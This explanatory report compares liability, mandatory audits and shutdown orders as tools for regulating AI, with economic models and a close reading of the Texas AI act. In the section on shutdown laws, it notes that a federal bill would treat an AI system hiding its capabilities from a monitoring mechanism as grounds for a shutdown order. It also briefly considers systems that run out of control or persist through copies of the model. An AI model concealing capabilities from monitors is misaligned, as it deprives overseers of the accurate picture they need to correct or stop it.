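# Liability, audits and shutdown powers as ways of regulating AI systems

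## What are the three approaches, and what sets each in motion?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely mainly on three approaches: liability, required audits and shutdown powers. Liability holds a person or firm legally responsible for a forbidden act or for harm, usually by making them pay. An audit law requires a firm to let an independent party check its systems or risk management against a stated standard. A shutdown power lets a public authority order a firm to suspend, restrict or stop a system. All three approaches predate AI. Careless drivers pay for the crashes they cause, inspectors check restaurant kitchens, and nuclear regulators can refuse to let a plant run.

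These laws cover developers, which build or train AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them. An employer that screens job applicants with software it has bought is a deployer. Some recent statutes apply only to developers of frontier models, which are very large general-purpose models. Several US laws and bills define these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

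Each approach has a recent American example. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is already law and forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require yearly independent audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to do so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a frontier system shut down. Congress had not passed it by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that its sponsor wanted a vote before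 the newly elected Congress sits.

### The ladder of fault

Liability laws differ most in how much blame they require. The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* ranks four states of mind "from highest to lowest": intentional, knowing, reckless and criminally negligent. The *Model Penal Code*, which many US states used as a template when they rewrote their criminal law, has the same four but uses "purposely" for intent. Civil law adds ordinary negligence below these, and strict liability ranks lowest because it applies regardless of anyone's state of mind.

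Suppose a developer sells software that screens job applicants, and the software rejects people over 50 far more often than younger ones. Discrimination law has its own rules for such a case, so the example only illustrates the three approaches.

- Intent: the managers want to keep older applicants out. In the wording of the Texas code, that result is their "conscious objective or desire".
- Knowledge: the managers want only a faster hiring tool, but test results have made them aware that it is reasonably certain to turn older people away. They sell it anyway.
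- Recklessness: an engineer has warned them of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and they consciously disregard it. Their conduct must also be a gross deviation from the care that an ordinary person would take.
- Criminal negligence: the risk never crosses their minds, although it should have, and missing it is a gross deviation from ordinary care.
- Ordinary negligence: they fail to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a careful competitor would run. The lapse need not be gross.
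- Strict liability: they took every reasonable precaution, the harm happened regardless, and they still have to pay.

Intent-based liability, the top rung, arises only if the accused meant to cause the forbidden result, so it reaches the managers in the first case and none of the others. The distinction between intent and knowledge matters most for software, because a commercial developer seldom wants its product to hurt anyone but may well foresee that it will. Foresight alone does not satisfy a rule that requires intent, though it may help persuade a court that there was intent.

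Under both codes, a prosecutor who proves a higher state of mind has also proved the lower ones, but proving recklessness does not prove intent. If a crime requires a guilty mind and the statute does not say which kind, recklessness is enough under both codes. A legislature that writes "with intent" into a criminal law therefore makes the law narrower than it would be without those words.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A manager who leaves a test report unopened because they suspect what it contains may therefore count as knowing its contents. No similar rule allows suspicion to count as intent.

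The ladder comes from criminal law, but legislatures also use its terms in civil statutes, such as the Texas AI act. In both settings, the relevant state of mind is that of a person or a firm, regardless of whether the software itself could intend anything.

### Penalties for the state, damages for the victim

"Liability" covers both public and private cases. In a public case, a prosecutor or an attorney general (a state's chief legal officer) acts for the community. The defendant may go to prison or have to pay the government, through either a criminal fine or a civil penalty, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. In a private case, a victim sues under tort law, the rules on civil wrongs. If the victim wins, the court orders the defendant to pay them damages.

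The Texas AI act shows how easily the word "liability" misleads. A violator is "liable to this state for a civil penalty", only the attorney general can bring the case, and the act gives individuals no right to sue over a violation. Someone hurt by an unlawful system gets none of that money, though a reader who hears that Texas "imposes liability" for discriminatory AI could easily assume otherwise.

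One event can produce both kinds of case, since most crimes that hurt someone are also torts. Legislatures sometimes rely on victims and sometimes on officials, and the legal economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains the choice mainly in terms of information. The victim of a car crash usually knows who caused it, or can easily find out. Letting victims keep the damages gives them a reason to come forward and testify, and spares the state the expense of an investigation. Officials do better when finding the violator takes effort or recognising the danger takes expertise. Ordinary people cannot enter and inspect a nuclear plant or a drug factory, and most could not judge the risk if they did.

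AI harms fall on both sides of that line. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car knows roughly whom to sue. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked her last, let alone why. Nobody outside a frontier developer can easily see how it tests an unreleased model. On Shavell's reasoning, the last two cases call for public enforcement.

State frontier laws mostly follow that pattern. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's frontier law expressly bars private suits. It also notes that California's law reserves civil penalties to the attorney general but lets employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for raising concerns. The California rule draws on people who already have the information. Shavell would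 go further, and thinks larger rewards for insiders who report violations look promising. His worry about paying informants in general is that money also attracts false reports, which the state must then be able to check.

### Before harm and after it

Shavell also sorts legal tools into three kinds by when they take effect. The law can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir stops people from polluting it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows. For example, a hotel without the required sprinklers owes a fine even if it never has a fire. Or it can make someone pay only after harm occurs, as tort law does.

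Damages come only after a system has caused harm. A penalty for intent can come sooner, because the forbidden aim is itself the offence. Criminal law punishes a gunman who shoots at someone and misses, and a statute can likewise penalize building an AI system for a bad purpose before it has hurt anyone.

Audits come before harm and happen on a scheduled date, whether or not anyone suspects the firm of wrongdoing. The auditor's task varies. In Illinois, the auditor will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, including the duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is the developer's plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The *Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have a licensed private body called an independent verification organization (IVO) judge whether such a framework is adequate, which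 is much harder. An auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass a firm that fully followed a weak plan.

Shutdown laws contain two elements, a capability and an order, and either can exist without the other. A shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a system or cut off access to it. A law can require a developer to maintain that capability at all times, as a building code requires sprinklers, so a developer without it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. A shutdown order is an authority's binding instruction to suspend, restrict or stop the system, and it comes only after something has happened. Without an order, a developer that has the capability decides for itself when to stop. An order may achieve nothing if the developer lacks the capability.

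Under the Kill Switch bill, a shutdown order is both a response to one incident and a way to prevent the next. The incident that permits an order need not have hurt anyone. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, it is enough that a system, outside structured testing, conceals one of its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism. Shavell allows for this combination when he notes that the law may prevent one act, such as firing a gun, because of an earlier one, such as brandishing it. The closest older tool is the injunction, a court order to stop a dangerous activity. In Shavell's scheme, a private party requests the injunction, whereas the authority itself starts the process for a shutdown order.

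### The approaches side by side

The table describes simplified forms that no actual statute matches exactly. It splits liability in two because a penalty for intent and damages for harm have different triggers and different plaintiffs. The last column covers the shutdown order, not the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which works more like the audit duty because it applies before any incident.

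| | Liability: penalty for intent | Liability: damages for harm | Required audit | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An act with a forbidden aim | Harm to someone | A date in the calendar, for any firm the law covers | An incident or serious danger that the statute describes |
| When it acts | After the act, sometimes before any harm | After harm | Before harm, at regular intervals | After a warning sign or a first harm, to prevent more |
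| Who acts | Prosecutor or attorney general | Victim, through a court | Independent auditor; a public authority if the firm neglects its duty | Public authority |
| What they must show | That the accused meant the forbidden result | Harm and its cause; in a negligence case, carelessness too | Whether the firm meets the standard; no harm or fault | That the incident or danger is real |
| Remedy | Fine or civil penalty; prison for some crimes | Money for the victim | A report and corrections; a penalty for skipping the audit | Suspension, restriction or shutdown |
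| What a mistake costs | A careless firm escapes, or an innocent one pays | A victim goes without, or a firm overpays | False reassurance, or wasted fees and staff time | Users lose a service at once, or the danger continues |

Mistakes in awarding damages are the easiest to correct. Shavell treats a payment as a transfer of purchasing power, which uses up few resources in itself, and an appeal court can reverse a wrong award. A failure to deter is more serious, because damages come only after someone has been harmed.

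A wrongful shutdown order does immediate harm, because businesses and public services that depend on the system lose it while the order is disputed. Under the Kill Switch bill, a developer's petition for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Failing to order a shutdown could be far worse if the system is out of control. The authority has to weigh these two possible errors quickly, and probably on poor evidence.

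An audit against a poor standard costs money every year, and a passing report may persuade people that somebody has dealt with the problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Requiring such an audit is an example of acting too early. Relying only on damages runs the opposite risk, because the evidence comes only after the harm has happened.

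Statutes mix the types. Texas's law is based on intent, but the state's attorney general can also seek injunctions, and state agencies can suspend a violator's professional licence. A defendant there can escape liability by discovering the violation through its own testing, which gives the law some of the function of an audit. Illinois backs its audit duty with civil penalties. The Kill Switch bill would have officials verify, by audit or inspection, that a developer had carried out an order, and would impose fines for each day the developer disobeyed.

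The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes independent verification, such as audits, as a middle ground between a company's assessment of itself and direct government review. California's 2025 frontier law is harder to classify. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it penalizes violations, but it does not require yearly audits as Illinois does. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* contrasts the law both with systems that require approval in advance and with reliance on liability after the fact.

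## Why would a regulator choose one approach over another?

Economists who study accidents start from the premise that safety costs money and that some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. They think a regulator should choose the rule that gets firms to take the worthwhile precautions at the lowest overall cost. That choice depends largely on who understands the danger and whether the firm could pay for the harm.

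### The Hand formula

The best-known test in American law for whether a precaution is worthwhile comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug readjusted the lines that held the barge *Anna C* to a pier in New York Harbor. The lines failed, the barge drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Nobody was on board to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

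A federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the loss if she did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner is careless if it skips a precaution when

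B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not assign numbers to any of the three quantities, and he declined to set a general rule for attendants, who "must go ashore at times".

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer could spend $40 million on extra testing and security, which would cut the chance of its system causing $10 billion of harm over the next year from 1% to 0.4%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $40 million. Because this $60 million reduction exceeds the $40 million cost, a developer that skips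 the precaution is negligent under the Hand formula.

In theory, liability can lead a developer to choose the level of care that is best for society without any official specifying the precautions. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h for the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as low as possible. Under strict liability, the firm pays h whenever it causes an accident, so it faces the same total and chooses the level of care that minimizes it. Under negligence, the firm chooses that level because a firm that meets the court's standard owes nothing.

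Under a negligence rule, a court must work out how much care the firm should have taken, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. The choice of rule also affects both how carefully a firm acts and how much it does. A careful developer with ten systems on the market pays for the accidents of all ten under strict liability and for none of them under negligence. Shavell therefore expects negligence rules to permit too much of a risky activity, even when everyone engaged in it is careful.

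### Shavell's four considerations

These results assume that victims sue, that firms can pay and that courts cost nothing to run. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and direct regulation when those assumptions fail.

A regulator might choose liability when firms understand the risk better than it does. A regulator that does not understand an activity will require the wrong precautions, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law to govern AI risk, considers this the main advantage of liability. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that even the leading laboratories do not really know how to build safe systems, and that governments will struggle to match their expertise. A developer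 liable for all the harm from a disaster might also decide to wait six months for better safety tools, a precaution that regulations could easily omit.

Another factor is whether the firm that causes harm can pay for it. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds its assets.

The injurer may also never be sued, as when a job applicant never learns that software ranked her last. Even victims who know that an AI system harmed them may be unable to prove it because, as Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the systems are opaque and several firms may have helped build and deploy them. Courts can partly correct for this with larger awards. If injurers pay in only one case out of four, damages under Shavell's formula are four times the harm, so the expected payment equals the harm. This works only if the firm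 can afford the larger award.

The last consideration is administrative cost. Society pays for lawsuits only when harm occurs, but it pays for inspections every year, including inspections of firms that would never have hurt anyone. This favours liability when accidents are rare, although each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

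Shavell judged that governments had made broadly sensible choices, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI is harder to place because the developer's superior knowledge favours liability, but the possible size of the harm favours regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

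### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $2 billion. If its system causes the $10 billion harm, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims are not compensated for the other $8 billion. Legal economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $100m | $40m | $60m |
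| Expected damages the developer pays | $20m | $8m | $12m |

The precaution still costs $40 million, so a developer with $2 billion in assets that cares only about money skips it. Raising the damages doesn't change this, because the developer cannot pay even the ordinary award. Under strict liability, a developer would need about $6.7 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so this one would save the whole $20 million, and the threshold falls to $4 billion. That is still more than the developer has, so it skips the precaution under either rule.

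A regulator could instead fine the developer for skipping the precaution, whether or not any harm follows. Under strict liability, the precaution costs the developer $40 million and saves it $12 million, so the fine must add at least $28 million to the expected cost of skipping it. A fine capped at $1 million cannot do this, even if the regulator catches every offender. A fine of $1 million a day for a year comes to $365 million, which is enough if the chance of detection exceeds about 8% (28 divided by 365). The developer can pay that out of its $2 billion, so the fine can deter it even where damages would exceed what it can pay.

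Shavell describes two other remedies. The first is a tax on the expected harm, here $100 million without the precaution and $40 million with it. The developer could afford either, and the $60 million saving would persuade it to take the precaution. But the state would have to estimate the risk in advance, and governments seldom use such taxes for dangerous activities. The second is criminal law, because people willing to risk a company's assets may be unwilling to risk prison.

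### Punishing bad aims and leaving the rest alone

Shavell notes that if penalties are so severe that firms expect to pay more than the harm they cause, they will spend too much on precautions and do too little of a useful activity. A startup that faces ruin or prison for an honest mistake may not build anything.

That worry mostly disappears when the penalty requires intent. Society loses little by completely deterring people from building systems to defraud pensioners, because such systems provide no service that the law needs to protect. Shavell's closest analysis concerns what he calls "illicit" utility, such as the satisfaction of spitefully destroying another person's property. If society refuses to count that satisfaction as a benefit, it may need a penalty larger than the harm to deter the act. He has doubts about the assumption, because it ignores some of what people want. A more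 practical argument is that people with bad aims usually try to hide what they are doing and often escape, so those the authorities catch should face larger penalties.

An intent rule also requires little technical knowledge from the government. Proving intent may be hard, but nobody has to decide how much testing a language model needs. Developers with lawful aims have no new standard to meet and no auditor to pay. This appeals to a legislature that wants to stop misuse without slowing an industry.

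However, the rule does nothing about accidents. The $2 billion developer does not want a disaster, so a penalty for intentional harm does not change its incentives.

### The firm writes the plan and others check it

The daily fine also has a weakness, because a regulator can punish a developer for skipping a precaution only if the regulator knows which precaution to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains how regulators in other industries have avoided this problem.

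A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney. This works well if firms are alike and their methods change slowly. The regulator can also limit a result, such as the amount of smoke, and leave the method to the firm, if it can measure the result cheaply. If firms vary widely and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommend a third option, which they call management-based regulation. The law requires each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and officials or outside auditors may then check the plan and whether the firm follows it.

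Meat processing is one example. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to find the points in their own production where contamination could be controlled, set a limit at each point, monitor it and keep records. A plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can review it and take samples. Chemical plants came under similar rules after an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. They must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

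AI seems to fit the conditions. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese bases the case for this kind of regulation on AI's "extreme heterogeneity." Coglianese and Crum (2025) add in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI. They prefer a leash, which allows movement but, they stress, protects people only while somebody holds it. Catastrophic risk is also very hard to measure by results. A developer with a 1% yearly risk and one with a 0.4% risk will both almost certainly get through the year without a catastrophe, so the regulator will see no difference between them.

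Sometimes a regulator can change what firms do just by requiring them to study a problem. A Massachusetts law requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but it does not require them to carry out the plan. Many do anyway, since using fewer chemicals can save money. In one survey, about 80% of the plants reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified.

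The precaution in the example is different, because it would cost the developer $40 million and save it only $12 million. In such cases, which Coglianese and Lazer think are probably the most common, the law has to enforce both the planning and the execution. Enforcing execution alone can discourage planning. They imagine a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, making planning worth $100,000 on average. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, planning loses the firm $100,000 on average. The firm is then better off not planning.

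A firm that has to write a plan may still leave out expensive measures, so someone has to judge the plan's quality, which takes expertise that governments often lack. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 finding by Congress's audit office that meat inspectors generally lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the plans they were checking. Tighter rules about what a plan must contain help inspectors, but they reduce the flexibility that firms were meant to gain by writing their own plans. Looser rules make it hard for an inspector to say that a firm has broken them, and they let a friendly inspector excuse almost anything.

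An audit of the example developer would therefore catch the missing precaution if the plan promised it, or if the auditor had the skill and authority to say that the plan should have included it. In either case, the audit could also provide the 8% chance of detection that makes the daily fine work.

### The value of being able to stop

Audits, and fines for skipped precautions, both depend on somebody recognising the danger in advance. Tran doubts that this is always possible for AI. Some harms emerge only once people are using a system, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Tran concludes that the law needs better ways to respond after harm, mainly compensation. The same uncertainty is also a reason to keep the power to stop a system, because an authority with that power can let the system run, watch what happens and reverse its decision.

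If a shutdown order would avert half of the $10 billion harm, it would save $5 billion multiplied by the chance of the harm, on average. If it would also cost users and the developer $200 million in lost service, the savings would exceed the cost only when that chance is above 4%. At the original 1%, the order would save $50 million on average, a quarter of its cost.

Then an incident occurs, and the authority raises its estimate to 10%. Shutting down now saves $500 million on average, which is $300 million more than it costs. If the chance of such an incident during the year is 5%, the ability to shut down is worth $15 million at the start of the year (5% of $300 million), even though the authority will probably never use it. Economists call this an option value. It is a rough ceiling on what the developer should have to spend each year to build and maintain a shutdown capability.

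If an authority orders a shutdown whenever the risk is just above the 4% threshold, about 24 out of 25 orders will stop a system that would not have caused the harm. Each order would be justified, but most would look foolish afterwards, and officials who fear embarrassment may wait for stronger proof. But a late order may avert less of the harm, and if it averts only a tenth, it is not justified until the risk reaches 20%.

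### What the example leaves out

Nobody knows what the 1% would be in reality. If the risks with and without the precaution were both a tenth as large, the $40 million would prevent only $6 million of expected harm, but if they were ten times as large, it would prevent $600 million. The shutdown figures also hold only if an order works, which it might not if other people already had copies of the model.

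The example puts a dollar price on deaths, assumes that victims always sue and win, and ignores the cost of courts, auditors and inspectors. It also assumes that the developer cares only about money, whereas real managers may care about strangers' lives and their company's reputation. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, identifies pressures that push AI companies towards too little care, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. The hope of a government bailout can make a firm even less careful. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight. The finding that a firm can cause more damage than it can lose is more robust, and this gap grows with the size of the possible disaster.

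### Weil's proposal

Weil wants to close that gap within tort law. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a developer liable for a million deaths would go bankrupt. Insurance increases how much harm a firm can pay for, but Weil told the AXRP podcast that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use.

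Under this proposal, courts would collect the money earlier, after smaller accidents. When an AI system causes a harm that the developer can pay for, and the accident could plausibly have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. It would base them on the uninsurable risk that the developer should have known it was taking when it released the system.

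Suppose that, in the example, the same flaw also creates a 5% chance of a $50 million accident, which the precaution would cut to 2%. The uncollectable part of the catastrophe is $8 billion, and 1% of that is $80 million. To recover $80 million on average from an accident with a 5% chance, the court has to add $1.6 billion to the $50 million award. Counting both kinds of accident, the developer now expects to pay $102.5 million without the precaution and $41 million with it. The precaution costs $40 million and saves $61.5 million, so the developer takes it.

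Weil would combine this with strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to it. By February 2026, when Harvard (2026) announced a talk by Weil, the framework also included compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

US law is an obstacle to this use of punitive damages. Courts currently award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages. In the example, that ratio is 32 to 1. A legislature could relax the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. In the online post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the proposals are controversial, but says most critics doubt either that the risk is catastrophic or that the proposals are politically feasible.

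Juries would also have to estimate a risk that experts dispute. Weil replies that their estimates can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. That is right in principle, but bias seems likely. Jurors who have just heard about a narrow escape may overestimate the danger, and those who regard human extinction as science fiction may put it at zero.

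A more serious problem is that developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a $20 million filter would eliminate the $50 million accidents but leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The developer would buy the filter and skip the precaution against catastrophe, and everyone would lose the warning that a small accident gives. Weil accepted this point in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The answer proposed there is to concentrate punitive damages on the kinds of accident whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would then have to identify those kinds of accident, and it may have little evidence to do so if the system is poorly understood.

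The scheme also collects nothing if the catastrophe happens first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law has limited power to address frontier risk and should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem of developers imposing risks on other people. Weil does not object to safety rules as long as they leave victims free to sue.

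## What must be proved under a law that punishes intent?

The Texas act is the main American example of an AI law that punishes bad aims and leaves most other conduct unregulated. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which created the act, defines an AI system as almost any software that turns inputs into predictions, content or decisions, so the act covers résumé filters as well as frontier models. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys such a system in Texas, does business there or makes a product that Texans use.

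The attorney general must prove what someone intended to win most cases. The wording of this requirement varies by prohibition, which affects who escapes liability.

| Forbidden conduct | Who must comply | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting or encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Anyone who develops or deploys a system | An intentional aim |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone who develops or deploys a system | Intent to discriminate |
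| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Anyone who develops or deploys a system | "Sole intent" |
| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone who develops or distributes a system | "Sole intent" |
| Sexual text chat in which a system imitates a child | Anyone who develops or distributes a system | Developing or distributing it "intentionally" |
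| Giving people a social score that may lead to unfair treatment | Government bodies | Intent to assign the score |
| Identifying a person from biometric data or scraped images without consent, in breach of their rights | Government bodies | The purpose of identifying that person |
| Capturing fingerprints, face geometry and the like for commercial use without notice and consent | Anyone under an older Texas privacy law | None stated |

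"Sole intent" is the hardest of these to prove, because on a literal reading any second purpose defeats the case. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs could say that it also wanted to build a general image editor. Sole intent is even harder to prove for general-purpose systems such as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Grok was criticized for letting users make pornographic deepfakes, as Klibanoff reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), but people also use it for many other things, so the attorney general could hardly show that its developer built it only to make deepfakes.

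The ban on infringing constitutional rights also has little effect on private firms. The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company that deletes a post does not normally violate anyone's freedom of speech. The act states that the section containing the ban creates no new constitutional rights.

### What developers, deployers and agencies must do

Private developers and deployers have few duties beyond avoiding the forbidden conduct. They do not have to test for bias, assess risks, publish a plan or hire an auditor. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

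Public agencies have additional duties. An agency must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious, and state agencies must list the AI systems they use. But an agency can put off a new duty until the legislature appropriates money for it. The bans on social scores and biometric identification by government also do not cover public universities and hospital districts, because the definition of a government body excludes them.

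The discrimination ban has two exemptions for industries with their own regulators. It does not apply to insurance services if insurance law already regulates the insurer's discrimination or unfair practices. A federally insured bank complies automatically if it follows all banking laws.

The act also creates a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets firms test AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual state licences. Applicants must describe the system, assess its benefits and explain how they would limit any harm. Participants must report every quarter on the system's performance and risks. The sandbox protects them from other Texas rules, but the state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, including the one on discrimination.

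### Investigation, cure and penalties

Only the attorney general can sue, and an investigation starts with a complaint submitted through an official website. The attorney general may then issue a civil investigative demand, which is a written order to hand over information. It can cover a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards, and any other documents reasonably necessary. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the act in this way widens the state's power to investigate while limiting what the state can punish.

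If the attorney general concludes that a firm has broken the law, the firm gets 60 days to fix the problem. If it does so, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, it cannot be sued. A firm that meant to discriminate might therefore avoid any penalty by withdrawing its tool, although the law does not define what counts as a fix.

For a firm that does not cure a violation, the civil penalties are:

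- $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking a promise made in the written statement of cure;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for one that the court considers incurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

After a court finds a violation, a state agency that licenses the firm can fine it up to an additional $100,000 if the attorney general recommends further action. The attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, even though the act forbids developing one with harmful intent.

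A developer is not liable merely because somebody else misused its system. The act also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback or its own testing, which gives firms a reason to test. A firm that substantially follows the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, or a similar framework is protected only if its own internal review discovers the violation. Lawyers often treat compliance with the NIST framework as a safe harbour without this condition.

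### How the duty of care disappeared

The act began as a very different bill. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, proposed a law on "high-risk" systems, those that strongly influence decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. His *H.B. No. 1709* would have required developers, distributors and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Developers would have had to give customers a written report on each system's limits and risks. Deployers would have had to assess the system's impact every year and stop using it if they had reason to know it broke the rules. Small businesses would have been exempt.

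That was a negligence standard supported by paperwork. It resembled a law Colorado passed in 2024 and has since repealed. Capriglione had argued, according to Pluribus News, that AI threats were "too serious to piecemeal a solution" and that clear rules would reassure investors.

Opponents of the bill focused on cost. Bloomberg Government's January 2025 opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* called it the strictest state restriction on AI in the country and warned that it would raise costs for Texas businesses in every industry. Free-market and libertarian groups attacked it as a "blue-state model", a damaging label in a Republican legislature. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports that the Trump administration's hands-off approach and talk of a race with China strengthened their case.

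In March 2025 Capriglione replaced the bill with one built around intent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, had criticised the original but called the new version a "sensible course correction". Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, found it "far more minimalist". The new bill also barred AI systems from intentionally discriminating against political viewpoints, but legislators removed that rule before the final vote.

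The Texas House passed *H.B. No. 149* (2025) by 146 votes to 3, the Texas Senate passed it by 31 to 0, and the House then accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17. Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws at the time. In a message attached to the signed bill, Governor Greg Abbott wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would ultimately say. The US Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill nine days later.

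The act still contains traces of the older approach. It presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from a draft that did. An analysis of the bill by the Texas Legislature cites witnesses who warned that AI systems "may inadvertently" perpetuate bias or make wrong decisions about consumers, but most of the final prohibitions do not cover inadvertent harm.

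### A hiring tool that rejects more women

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company that screens applicants with an AI tool. The tool passes 600 of the men (60%) and 420 of the women (42%), so women pass at 0.70 times the rate of men.

Under US employment guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio like this is generally evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths, or 0.80. Here, 60 more women would have to pass to reach that ratio. Courts also consider whether the gap could be due to chance, and many look for a difference of at least two standard deviations. The difference here is about eight standard deviations with 1,000 applicants of each sex, but the same pass rates with 50 of each would give about 1.8, and the claim would be much weaker.

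A rejected woman could use these figures in a disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, without proving that the company wanted fewer women. The company would have to show that the tool measures something the job requires and that business necessity justifies its use. Even then, she could win by identifying an equally useful method with a smaller impact that the company refused to adopt. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to make such cases a low priority, but his order did not take away applicants' own right to sue.

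Under the Texas act, the ratio of 0.70 is not enough to prove intent, because the act states that a disparate impact does not "by itself" demonstrate an intent to discriminate. This wording still allows the attorney general to use the figures alongside other evidence.

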